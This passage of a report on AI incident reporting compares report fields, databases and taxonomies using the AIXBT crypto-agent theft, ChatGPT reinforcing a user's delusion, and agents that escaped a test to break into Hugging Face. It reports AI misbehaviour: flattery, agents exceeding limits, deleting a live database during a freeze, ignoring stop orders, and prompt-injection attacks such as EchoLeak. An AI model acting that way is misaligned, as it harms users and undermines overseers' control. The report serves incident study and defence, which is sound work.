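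All this detail takes time to report, and a small company with one compromised chatbot might well leave most of the form empty. Bieringer and colleagues expect attacks on AI to produce many more incidents than software bugs do, because an attack may succeed on one query and fail on the next. They therefore want reporting to be quick, but they also want more information than a CVE entry contains. They propose reusing documents that developers already write, such as model cards, and making everything machine-readable. They concede that there is little experience of what the minimum set of questions should be.

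### What an agent adds

An image classifier takes one input and returns one output, so a report can often include both, but an agent pursues a goal over many steps, reading documents, calling programs and sometimes instructing other agents. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. Their central proposal is to record the trajectory, the whole sequence of steps that led to the harm, including the messages, the agent's written reasoning, the origin of any outside data, and the actions it took. The text that misled an agent may disappear when the task ends, so somebody has to save it before then, in a form that nobody can alter.

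A security report needs a separate record of everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory. Without it, investigators can't tell whether an attacker tampered with the memory, possibly long before the harm. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but it does not prescribe fields for memory writes, tool calls or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromise that builds up slowly may go unnoticed for longer than six months.

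They would list the tools the agent could use and the ones it did use, including what it sent to each tool and what came back. They compare agents to Android apps, which often ask for more permissions than they need. The record of actual use helps separate causes that look alike from outside. The tool may have malfunctioned, an attacker may have compromised it, the agent may have chosen the wrong tool, or the agent may have been following an attacker's instructions when it used a harmless one.

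Permissions and delegation show on whose authority the agent acted. An agent may use its owner's account, with all the owner's access, or an identity of its own with narrower rights. It may also have received the task from another agent. Pustozerova and colleagues would record the whole chain back to whoever started it, along with the trust boundaries, meaning which people and components the system was designed to trust. In the AIXBT case, those two fields might have settled the dispute. The chain starts in the dashboard if 0rxbt was right, with instructions that the agent had every reason to treat as its owner's, or with a stranger's post on social media if The Block's reporter was right.

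They apply the same distinction between design and use to autonomy. A developer may allow an agent to run without supervision, but during the incident a person may have pressed "approve" before the harmful step. A report that described only the design would omit that person's role.

Such detailed records create their own risks. An attacker could strike a company that has a duty to report, purely to make it reveal its secrets in the report. A compromised agent could falsify its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence that a company keeps from the smaller part that it discloses, and they suggest that standard reports use broad categories and avoid narrative text. This seems sensible for a break-in, but it would remove most of the value of a report about a delusion, where the narrative is the evidence.

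### Incidents without an attacker

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from accidents. They borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a crash back from a pilot's mistake to the conditions in the cockpit and the habits of the airline. Their framework has three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include training data, users' feedback, the standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Ezell and colleagues' example is the sycophantic GPT-4o update.
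- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a misleading web page.
- Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes closest to the harm, in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

A coding assistant adding payments to a website could make all four kinds of cognitive error. It might overlook code that already does part of the job, fail to understand that subscribers pay every month, build its own form for card details when a safer one exists, or leave out code to handle failed payments. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

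The framework fits Brooks's case quite well, even though his chatbot could do little beyond writing to him. Training that favoured agreeable replies would be a system factor. The long conversation, full of ChatGPT's own earlier claims, was part of the context. Treating those claims as proof that the discoveries were real was an error of understanding. Each cause suggests a different remedy, and a developer who read only "sycophancy" in a report would look at the training and overlook the length of the conversation.

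This framework also covers attacks, although Pustozerova and colleagues describe it as one for non-security incidents. Ezell and colleagues count malicious instructions hidden in a web page or e-mail as a contextual factor. Their main case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious e-mail extract confidential data. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for its user's or had recognised them and complied anyway. They wanted the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the record of Microsoft's repair. An investigator of Brooks's case would ask OpenAI for much the same information.

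Compared with that framework, Pustozerova and colleagues mainly add memory reads and writes, delegation and trust boundaries, and communication between agents. These can also matter when investigating behaviour harms. Futurism reports that Brooks had increasingly confided in ChatGPT about personal troubles during his divorce. Nobody tampered with ChatGPT's memory, but an investigator would still want a log of what it read from memory, because the log could show whether those confidences shaped its flattery.

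Sorted by the kind of report that needs them, the main fields look like this for the two cases:

| Field | Needed for | AIXBT | Brooks's delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Both | AIXBT, version not reported | ChatGPT, apparently the version restored in late April 2025 |
| Time | Both | 18 March 2025, 2 a.m. UTC | About three weeks in May 2025 |
| Harm | Both | Loss of 55.5 ETH | Damage to Brooks's mental health |
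| Inputs and outputs | Both | Two prompts and a transfer | More than a million words of conversation |
| Tools used | Both | The agent's wallet | None reported |
| Memory read and written | Both | Not reported | Access to earlier conversations, details not public |
| Other systems at risk | Both | Perhaps none if the dashboard was the cause, possibly many if the agent was | Other chatbots, judging by *DelusionEval* |
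| Attacker's way in | Security | The dashboard or social media posts | No attacker |
| Defences that failed | Security | Access control on the dashboard, in 0rxbt's account | – |
| Authority behind the instructions | Security | The owner's or a stranger's | – |
| Difficulty of repeating the attack | Security | Not reported | – |
| Who else knows the method | Security | Not reported | – |
| User's condition beforehand | Behaviour | – | No history of mental illness |
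| What the user came to believe and do | Behaviour | – | Believed he could break encryption, e-mailed the authorities |
| What relatives noticed | Behaviour | – | His brother suspected mania |
| Frequency in ordinary use | Behaviour | – | Unknown |

For AIXBT, the information for the security rows is either disputed or missing in the AI Incident Database's record and The Block's article. Anyone running a similar agent with a wallet would most want that information. McGregor and Grosse raise the risk to other systems as a security matter, but it belongs in both kinds of report, because the developer of another chatbot could also learn from Brooks's case. However, announcing an exploitable weakness early can do more harm the more products share it, whereas a harmful behaviour shared by many chatbots is a reason to warn people sooner.

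The person who suffered the harm can supply few of these fields. Ezell and colleagues would include the exact version, the tools and a redacted log in the report, and have developers keep the complete records for investigators. When they wrote, Anthropic stored conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if the conversations violated its rules. A delusion that develops over four months would outlast the default period, and so would a slow attack. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention where harm is more likely or more severe, for example when an agent has access to a user's accounts. A rule based on tools would probably not have extended retention for Brooks's conversations, which began with questions about pi.

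### When nobody knows whether there was an attacker

Separate fields for security are of little use if the reporter can't tell whether the incident was a security incident. After the AIXBT theft, the agent and its maintainer, 0rxbt, gave different accounts. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the agent's account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money, which 0rxbt denied. The agent also appeared to give the loss as only 30 ETH. If a form had begun by asking whether this was a security incident, the answer would have depended on who filled it in.

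McGregor and Grosse acknowledge that it may be unclear whether an incident reveals a vulnerability, so they want a clear path for turning a safety report into a security report, whether or not the two share a form. The first report could contain only what a witness can see, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer about the attacker. Staff with access to the logs would add the rest. A relative reporting that someone has stopped sleeping, for example, would not need to rule out an attacker first.

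This works only if the logs still exist when someone decides to investigate. An operator therefore has to save the agent's context as soon as something goes wrong, before anyone has classified the incident. This does little harm with a trading bot, but with a chatbot it can mean keeping a distressed person's private conversations. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how to balance evidence and data protection.

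Operators also sometimes have to publish before they know whether an incident was an attack. Those who treat every unexplained incident as an attack will hold back warnings that users need, but those who assume ordinary misbehaviour may publish a working attack method. For AIXBT, a notice that the agent had sent out money and that the dashboard was closed would have been safe under either explanation. Publishing the text of the prompts would not have been safe, at least until somebody had established whether they would work on other agents.

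General knowledge about attackers helps a little with the first guess. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheap and reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on a model. That makes 0rxbt's dashboard explanation plausible, but it is weak evidence because coaxing an agent with a few posts is also cheap.

Bieringer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove what caused a model's behaviour, and that deliberately corrupted training data can be hard to tell from data that is merely bad. Users' ratings raise the same problem. Ezell and colleagues list both sabotaged feedback and feedback that accidentally rewards the wrong thing, and a model trained on either could end up flattering people. OpenAI has not suggested that sabotage was behind its April update, but someone outside the company who saw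 only the flattery could not have ruled it out.

A scheme that accepts only one kind of incident has to determine which kind occurred before it can accept a report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim limit their study to safety and rights incidents and exclude those in which an outsider compromises the system, though they note that the two can be related. Under a system with that scope, the AIXBT theft would count only if the agent had made a mistake, not if somebody had broken in, and on 18 March 2025 the public could not tell which had happened.

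## How do existing databases sort the cases, and how consistently?

Public incident databases accept reports of delusions, thefts and frauds, and sort them afterwards. Most use a taxonomy, which is a fixed set of defined categories. The taxonomy determines which incidents a search for attacks returns, and which are counted together when a government wants to know how common a kind of harm is.

### What each scheme sorts by

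The AI Incident Database hosts taxonomies from three outside sources, which remain responsible for them, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*.

CSET's taxonomy sorts incidents by harm. It separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur. CSET counts a case as AI harm only if someone or something has suffered harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Many incidents in the AI Incident Database don't meet this test. In the information and communication sector, for example, the database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 82 incidents, of which 59 meet it.

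Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) sorts cases by technical cause. An annotator records what the system was for, such as recognising faces, which technology it used, and what went wrong technically, and labels each answer "known" or "potential". *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that these labels suit short or incomplete news reports, because an annotator can record a suspected cause without stating it as fact.

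The third source, the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether an AI or a human was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven broad domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. A language model assigned these labels to incidents in the AI Incident Database, using a tool that *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented as a proof of concept.

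AIAAIC's staff manually sort incidents and controversies by risk, harm, sector, system and governance. The OECD's monitor automatically groups news articles and labels the type of harm, its severity and who was affected. The OECD's separate reporting framework is a form for describing an incident and doesn't assign it to one category. McGregor and Grosse found the form's 29 fields unsuited to security work.

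Two collections from the security field leave out many AI behaviour harms. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) lists weaknesses rather than events and sorts them into security, ethics and performance. Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its site. MITRE ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques of people who attack AI systems, so it does not cover a delusion that nobody set out to cause.

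The newest scheme is for AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. They give separate fields to three facts that other databases often merge:

- causal role: whether the agent acted, was itself the target, or produced output that a person acted on
- disclosure class: whether the event was an attack in the wild, a failure with no adversary, a responsible disclosure or a research demonstration
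- realised harm: whether a real party suffered a consequence.

Their examples show why this is useful. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. EchoLeak, the vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, was only demonstrated, with no documented loss of customer data. Many collections would call both events incidents. The registry records realised harm in 179 of the 202 attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary, compared with 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. The overall share of entries with realised harm, 38%, therefore mostly reflects how many demonstrations researchers published, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it as the risk of using an agent.

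### The four cases under seven schemes

In the table below, ordinary type marks labels that a database has assigned. Italics mark the category that a scheme's definitions suggest where no assigned label is available.

| Scheme | Delusion | AIXBT | Face-swap fraud | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (harm) | *Intangible, unless the illness counts as observable injury* | *Tangible, financial loss* | *Tangible, financial loss* | *Unclear whether a break-in alone is observable damage* |
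| GMF (technical failure) | *Potential: training that rewarded agreement* | *Disputed: none in the model, or confusion about whose instructions to follow* | *None in the software, but it fooled the platform's face recognition* | *Potential: agents pursued the test beyond its limits* |
| MIT causal | AI, unintentional | Human, intentional | *Human, intentional* | *AI, intent debatable* |
| MIT domain | Overreliance and unsafe use | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | *Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation* | *At least four candidates* |
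| OECD monitor (harm) | Psychological | Economic or property, reputational | *Economic or property* | Economic or property, reputational |
| AVID | *Performance (psychological safety)* | *Security* | *Security, for the platform's login* | *Security, for the hole the agents used* |
| Agent Incident Registry | *Probably out of scope* | *Agent acted, in the wild, realised* | *Out of scope, as a deepfake* | *Agent acted, no adversary, realised* |

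In the delusion column, the OECD's label comes from its entry on Allan Brooks, while the MIT labels come from the AI Incident Database's Incident 1106, which is about several other chatbot users.

Incident 1106 is filed under "overreliance and unsafe use", a subdomain for users who trust an AI system too much or treat it as a person. This label describes what the user did, although the same record gives AI as the main cause. Other subdomains would fit about as well. A chatbot that tells a user a false discovery is real spreads misleading information, one that encourages dangerous acts exposes a user to harmful content, and one that flatters people against its designers' wishes could count as pursuing goals that conflict with theirs. Someone looking for chatbots that mislead people would miss Incident 1106 if they searched only the misinformation domain.

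Severity is even harder to record. Mylius's tool rated each incident on ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, damage to property and privacy infringement, but none of the ten covers psychological harm. A delusion that ended without injury or a large financial loss could therefore score low on every scale, even if it badly disrupted someone's life.

The OECD's monitor has a psychological category, and its classifier identified Brooks's case as an incident, but it was less consistent about the cause. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) gives a machine-written explanation for each of seven news articles, all describing the same 300 hours of conversation. Four explanations mention a malfunction, two don't, and one states that ChatGPT "did not malfunction per se" but that its design and training led to sycophancy.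 "Malfunction" has no settled meaning when a product pleases its users as it was trained to.

The AI Incident Database files the AIXBT theft under a subdomain that covers both unauthorised access and manipulation of a system. The label is therefore correct whichever account of the theft is true, but the operator of a similar agent can't use it to decide which fix to choose.

The labelled case most similar to the Nanjing fraud is clearly misclassified. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 992*, a scammer used a faked face and voice to pose as a businessman's friend and obtained 4.3 million yuan. The classifier marked the outcome as intentional and the main cause as AI, but the taxonomy defines improper use of an AI system as a human cause.

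The mistake seems to be common. The AI Incident Database shows 416 incidents labelled intentional, but only 281 with a human as the main cause and 8 with "other". Even if all 289 of those were intentional, the remainder must be labelled both intentional and caused by AI:

416 − (281 + 8) = 127 incidents at least

A few of these may be right, since the definition of "intentional" includes systems that someone programmed to deceive. But anyone who filtered the database for AI systems that caused harm on purpose would get at least one case of ordinary fraud by a person, and probably many.

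On 24 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the AI Incident Database's record of it, *Incident 1604*, linked to 12 reports but had no label from the MIT taxonomy. A classifier would have to choose one of several plausible subdomains: security vulnerabilities, because the agents got out through a flaw in a package-registry proxy; cyberattacks, which the taxonomy treats as something people use AI for; dangerous capabilities; or an AI pursuing its own goals. The record lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and harmed party.

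### One event or several?

Sorting by harm groups together cases that sorting by cause would separate. The OECD lists the same harm types for AIXBT and Hugging Face, although a thief caused the first incident and no person intended the second. The AI Incident Database's editors also group incidents by theme in periodic summaries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts 148 records added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. The chatbot theme includes the case of a California man whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before a suicide attempt, and a mass shooting that ChatGPT allegedly helped to plan. In this report's terms, the first is harm to a user from the chatbot's behaviour, and the second is a user's misuse of the chatbot against other people.

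The theme for agents and cybersecurity is just as mixed. It groups the Hugging Face break-in with an agent that tried to delete its user's e-mails despite orders to stop, and with a person who used a Morse code prompt to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Atherton describes these themes only as editorial groupings. They help readers browse but would make poor statistics on security incidents.

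Databases also differ in what they count as one event. The AI Incident Database has one record for the Hugging Face break-in, dated 11 July 2026. The OECD's monitor has two. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July. OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its models on 21 July, so the later date probably comes from press coverage. Anyone adding up the monitor's entries would count this break-in twice.

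The opposite happened with delusions. Incident 1106 groups many people's cases under one date in June 2025, including those of a Manhattan accountant, a man killed by police and several people committed to hospital by doctors. The OECD's entry on Brooks covers only him. But the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning and Scam Ads Lead to Financial Harm* (2026) combines a Chinese scam worth 4.3 million yuan with a Thai consumer body's unrelated plan to sue Meta over scam advertisements. The sum suggests that the Chinese case is Incident 992, from April 2023, so the monitor may have recorded an old fraud as news from June 2026.

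Kumar and colleagues handled duplicates more carefully. They found 602 candidate records, merged 115 duplicates by hand and listed every merger, so others can check the final count of 487. Even so, one record can represent a single error or a campaign with thousands of victims.

### Counts by domain

On 22 July 2026, the AI Incident Database had MIT labels for 988 incidents. Its page lists only the five largest domains, so the combined figure for the other two comes from subtraction.

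| MIT domain | Incidents | Share of labelled incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms | 40 | 4% |

The domain names are a little misleading. Of the 261 incidents under "AI system safety", 253 belong to the subdomain for systems that aren't capable or robust enough, although the name suggests agents that exceed their limits. That leaves at most eight for the rest of the domain, including AI systems that pursue their own goals. Delusions fall into the smallest group in the table, which has no more than 40 incidents. That count is a weak guide to how often delusions happen, because Incident 1106 alone covers several people and most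 victims never report anything.

Roughly four in ten incidents also had no MIT label by the end of July, when the database's incident numbers had reached 1,618. Including these incidents raises the share that are intentional. It is 42% in the labelled part, but the MIT AI Risk Repository, which applies its own classifier to the full dataset, puts it at about half, with deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the systems involved. The other taxonomies cover even fewer incidents. Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors fill in basic fields, such as date and deployer, for nearly every incident, but that most reports have no taxonomy labels.

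Even complete labels would not show how common each kind of harm is. Atherton explains that a cluster in the records can reflect what an editor chose to look into. After reports of faked media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press, worked backwards, and found a series of incidents that the international press had barely covered. The resulting cluster does not mean that Kosovo suddenly became a centre of AI harm in the summer of 2026.

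### 6,297 security records and 342 AI harms

The largest attempt to sort security and harm records together comes from OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) examined whether the risks that experts rank highest also appear most often in public records. Both help lead the list they were checking. They collected 7,714 records and obtained usable labels for 6,639.

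Lambros and Wilson sorted records by source, without reading each one to decide. They counted 6,297 security records, from CVE and two similar lists of software vulnerabilities, and 342 AI-harm records, from AIAAIC. This 18-to-1 ratio doesn't show how much more common security incidents are than other harms, because the vulnerability lists contain weaknesses, many of which perhaps nobody ever exploited, while AIAAIC contains events that happened and became public.

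Three language models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, then each classified every record under one of 20 risk categories or as "out of scope". Agreement among all three counted as high confidence, and three different answers marked a record as ambiguous. To check the labels, a reviewer went through 1,200 records, first without seeing the models' answers and then with them.

The models' accuracy varied widely between categories. They were right 93% of the time when they filed a record under prompt injection, but 13% of the time for weaknesses in vector databases, which AI systems use to look up text by meaning. They also confused attacks that expose a system's hidden instructions with attacks that override them, partly because attackers often do one to achieve the other.

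Three further categories overlap so much that human reviewers struggled to tell them apart too: misinformation, the use of AI as a weapon, and attacks that use images or sound to get past a safety filter. A deepfake video that spreads political lies can fit all three. The face-swap fraud would be similarly hard to classify, since Fu used AI against his victims and used video to get past a check.

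Before seeing the votes, the reviewer disagreed with the models on 75% of the records, and in the end overruled them on 553 of the 1,200, or 46%. The reviewer was one of the two authors, and no second person checked the decisions. These figures may therefore reflect one person's reading of the categories as much as the models' performance. The models all date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind current ones.

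The models classified 2,394 records as out of scope, more than a third of the total. Only 342 of all the records came from the harm database, so at least 2,052 of those out of scope came from lists of software vulnerabilities. Most of them therefore can't fit Lambros and Wilson's description of the out-of-scope records as real AI harms without a vulnerability in a language model, such as biased hiring tools and facial recognition that misidentifies people. Lambros and Wilson had searched the vulnerability lists for words such as "AI" and "machine learning", and the most likely explanation is that the search brought in many ordinary bugs.

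The study is also unclear about how it treated records that fit none of its categories. According to one passage, the models marked them as out of scope, but according to a later one, the classifier never did so and forced every record into a category. About 38% of the reviewer's 1,200 records belonged in no category.

This weakens the study's comparison between expert rankings and incident records. Experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, while in the records prompt injection ranked twelfth and misinformation second. Prompt injection may really be rarer in the records because companies defend against it, as Lambros and Wilson suggest, but misinformation may rank high partly because the models misclassified other records as misinformation.

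### What a small error rate does to a small category

As with OpenAI's count of users with rare psychiatric signs, the imbalance between 6,297 and 342 would cause trouble even for a very good classifier. Suppose that someone mixed the two groups together and asked a classifier to separate them again, and that it misfiled 5% of the security records as AI harm:

0.05 × 6,297 ≈ 315 false entries

If all 342 genuine AI harms also stayed in the category, it would hold 657 records, and a researcher looking through them for people harmed by chatbots would find that 48% were misfiled reports of software bugs. The same 5% error in the other direction would move only 17 records and barely change the security category.

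The 5% is invented for the example, but it is lower than the error rates that Lambros and Wilson measured for some categories. All 323 of their hand checks of label accuracy came from the security group, so the accuracy of their labels is unknown for AI-harm records, the smaller category, where errors matter more.

One remedy is to have people check every record in the small category. This would take fairly little work, because 657 records are far fewer than 6,639. It would catch the false entries, but not any harms that the classifier had wrongly filed under security.

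### Do people agree with each other?

Human judgement is the usual standard for testing a classifier, so it matters whether two people would sort the same incident the same way. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of incidents and would have agreed on 50% by guessing, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

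The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the language models. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act, values usually called fair and moderate. This version of kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones, so the reviewers were sometimes far apart.

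The team gave eight language models the same test. Four of them agreed with the reviewers' final consensus on the EU risk levels less than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five of the tracker's taxonomies. But the team had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, and with so few incidents, a single changed answer moves some scores by ten percentage points. A larger study is planned, with some incidents held back for testing.

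A model can also classify the same incident differently from one run to the next. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average and Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, 69%. Reclassifying a database's records with a cheap model could therefore change its totals without any new incidents.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, reports a higher figure, a kappa of 0.74 between two experts. The experts were reviewing labels that a language model had already assigned, which may explain part of the agreement. Two people who start from the same suggestion will probably agree more often than two who don't. Lambros and Wilson hid the models' votes from their reviewer at first to avoid this effect.

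Agreement also depends on the subject. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared a model with human raters on two topics. Agreement between the model and the humans on whether the relevant kind of event had occurred had a kappa of 0.83 for AI chatbots but 0.51 for the other topic, where agreement among the humans was 0.80. The study ran one model once, so the gap could partly be due to chance.

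With agents, the hard part of sorting a case is often deciding who caused it. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 of their 487 records because it was debatable whether the agent, a person or an attacker played the decisive part. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so they report no agreement figure. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. The flag is still useful, and it would suit the AIXBT case.

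### The study that classified every incident

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, proposes a single scheme for security teams, lawyers and accountants. Its nine categories are misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and theft of intellectual property, and they are divided into 53 more specific threats. To test the scheme, Huwyler classified 133 incidents reported to the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and all of them fitted. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain for 7 (5%).

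The fact that all 133 incidents fitted Huwyler's categories shows only that one person, who designed the categories, could find a place for each incident. Sorting the incidents into just "intended" and "unintended" would also cover nearly all of them, but it would hardly help a company decide what to fix. Huwyler had also used the AI Incident Database to decide which threats to include, so the database's incidents were likely to fit. The study doesn't report that a second person classified the same incidents.

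The 61% figure depends on an unusually broad definition of "misuse". Huwyler's category includes deepfakes and disinformation, but also prompt injection and jailbreaking, which manipulate the AI system itself. The AIXBT theft and the face-swap fraud would probably both count as misuse, although the MIT taxonomy separates attacks on AI systems from fraud committed with them. The published totals don't show how many of the 81 incidents were attacks on an AI system and how many were harmful uses of a working one.

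The share of incidents classed as misuse also depends on the period. In the labelled part of the AI Incident Database, which goes back years, 29% of incidents fall in MIT's domain for malicious actors and misuse. Among the 148 records from the summer of 2026, Atherton's themes for scams, influence operations and sexual imagery make up 43%. These shares and Huwyler's cover different years and use different definitions, so they don't contradict each other, but it would be unwise to quote any of them as "the share of AI incidents that are misuse".

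The study also contradicts itself. Its methods section describes incidents from 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. In its results, which cover less than six months of 2025, misuse ranks first and there are few cases of bias. Huwyler attributes the low number of bias cases to companies not disclosing such failures. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the two sections differ.

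A better test would use incidents that happened after the scheme was finished. The Hugging Face break-in is one, and it fits badly because none of the 53 threats describes an agent that exceeds its instructions without an attacker's involvement. "Unreliable outputs" comes closest, but its specific threats concern false, illogical or unsafe content, not actions such as a break-in. Someone aiming for 100% coverage could still put the incident in that category.

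### Why the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies

The AI Incident Database has never chosen an official taxonomy. According to Sidhu and colleagues, McGregor set it up on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They consider such disagreement less harmful than disagreement over what counts as an incident. Conflicting legal definitions can leave a company unsure whether it must report, a problem that differing taxonomies don't create. For Brooks, GMF could record a suspected fault in training while CSET's taxonomy recorded the harm.

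Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods used before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". If the editors had built the whole database around such a scheme, they would have to either keep useless categories or revise them and make old and new counts incomparable. Because the database keeps taxonomies separate from the basic record, they can add a new one and leave the old one in place.

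A language model tool like Mylius's can apply a new taxonomy to old incidents with less work, but it can also spread a mistake across the whole database in one run. In spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The tool stores a short reason for each decision, so readers can at least see why, for example, it attributed a scammer's fraud to an AI.

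Having several taxonomies helps only if editors or tools apply them to the same incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy covers the full database. The records for AIXBT, the 4.3-million-yuan fraud and the group of delusions have MIT labels but none from CSET or GMF. A researcher studying which technical faults lead to psychological harm would need both the cause and the harm for each incident. For these three, the researcher would have to read the reports to fill in whichever is missing.

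## Could model behaviour get identifiers like those for software vulnerabilities?

Taxonomies sort incidents after they happen. Security teams also share a list of the vulnerabilities behind incidents, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that a vendor and a customer can be sure they mean the same bug. A chatbot's tendency to confirm delusions does not qualify for that list. If it did, OpenAI's support staff could have matched Allan Brooks's e-mails to a known problem, and his brother could have looked it up.

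### How a weakness gets a CVE identifier

The process starts when someone reports a weakness to a numbering authority, an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to assign identifiers. Many are vendors that handle their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the authority closest to the product decides first whether to assign an identifier. If the weakness is already public and that authority declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides instead and can direct another authority to assign one.

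The authority has to judge whether the weakness is a vulnerability, which normally means someone could exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. If so, it reserves an identifier, often while the vendor is still working on a fix, and publishes the record when the vulnerability becomes public. It should assign an identifier even if no fix exists.

They may not refuse a CVE identifier just because the product uses AI, and the CVE list includes a few problems in machine-learning models. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) dates the first to 2019. That entry, CVE-2019-20634, concerns a system from the security company Proofpoint. The system's classification scores could help an attacker train a copy of its model, and the remedy was to reveal less information to outsiders. In the same year, researchers found a way to bypass Cylance's malware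 detector. The bypass received a public vulnerability note but no CVE identifier.

Of the four cases, the face-only login in Nanjing comes closest to an ordinary vulnerability. The face-swapping software worked as intended, so it would not get an entry. AIXBT's dashboard probably wouldn't either, because authorities should not assign identifiers to products that were never publicly available. The flaw that let OpenAI's agents escape could have an entry, but it would describe the faulty proxy, not the agents' behaviour.

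### Why a delusion scores zero

Most CVE records also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps companies decide what to fix first. The score combines how easily someone can exploit the vulnerability with how much damage this does. Version 3.1 of the standard calculates the damage from three ratings, for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A):

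impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Each rating is 0 for no effect, 0.22 for a low one and 0.56 for a high one. A weakness that let strangers give AIXBT any instruction would probably rate high for integrity, so the impact would be at least 0.56. In Brooks's case, nobody read data without permission, tampered with ChatGPT or cut off its users, so the result is:

1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0

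When the impact is zero, the standard sets the whole score to zero, however easily the harm arises and however badly the user suffers.

In practice, such a report would not reach the scoring stage. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds scores to CVE records, does not rate weaknesses that have no impact, on the grounds that such records should not exist under the CVE Program's own definition.

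CVSS rates integrity by what an attacker can modify, so ChatGPT's false claims about broken encryption would not by themselves count as a loss of integrity. The definition from the International Organization for Standardization, which Bieringer and colleagues summarise as covering a system's accuracy and completeness, could be stretched to include them. But if every false answer counted as a loss of integrity, every language model would have a vulnerability at release.

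Version 4.0 of CVSS takes some account of injury. It rates the effects on other systems separately from those on the vulnerable one, and CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* lists a "Safety" value for cases where a person "can be predictably injured". This suits a case like a hacked insulin pump. But the injury has to result from someone exploiting a vulnerability, and nobody exploited one in Brooks's case.

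### Where vendors send behaviour reports

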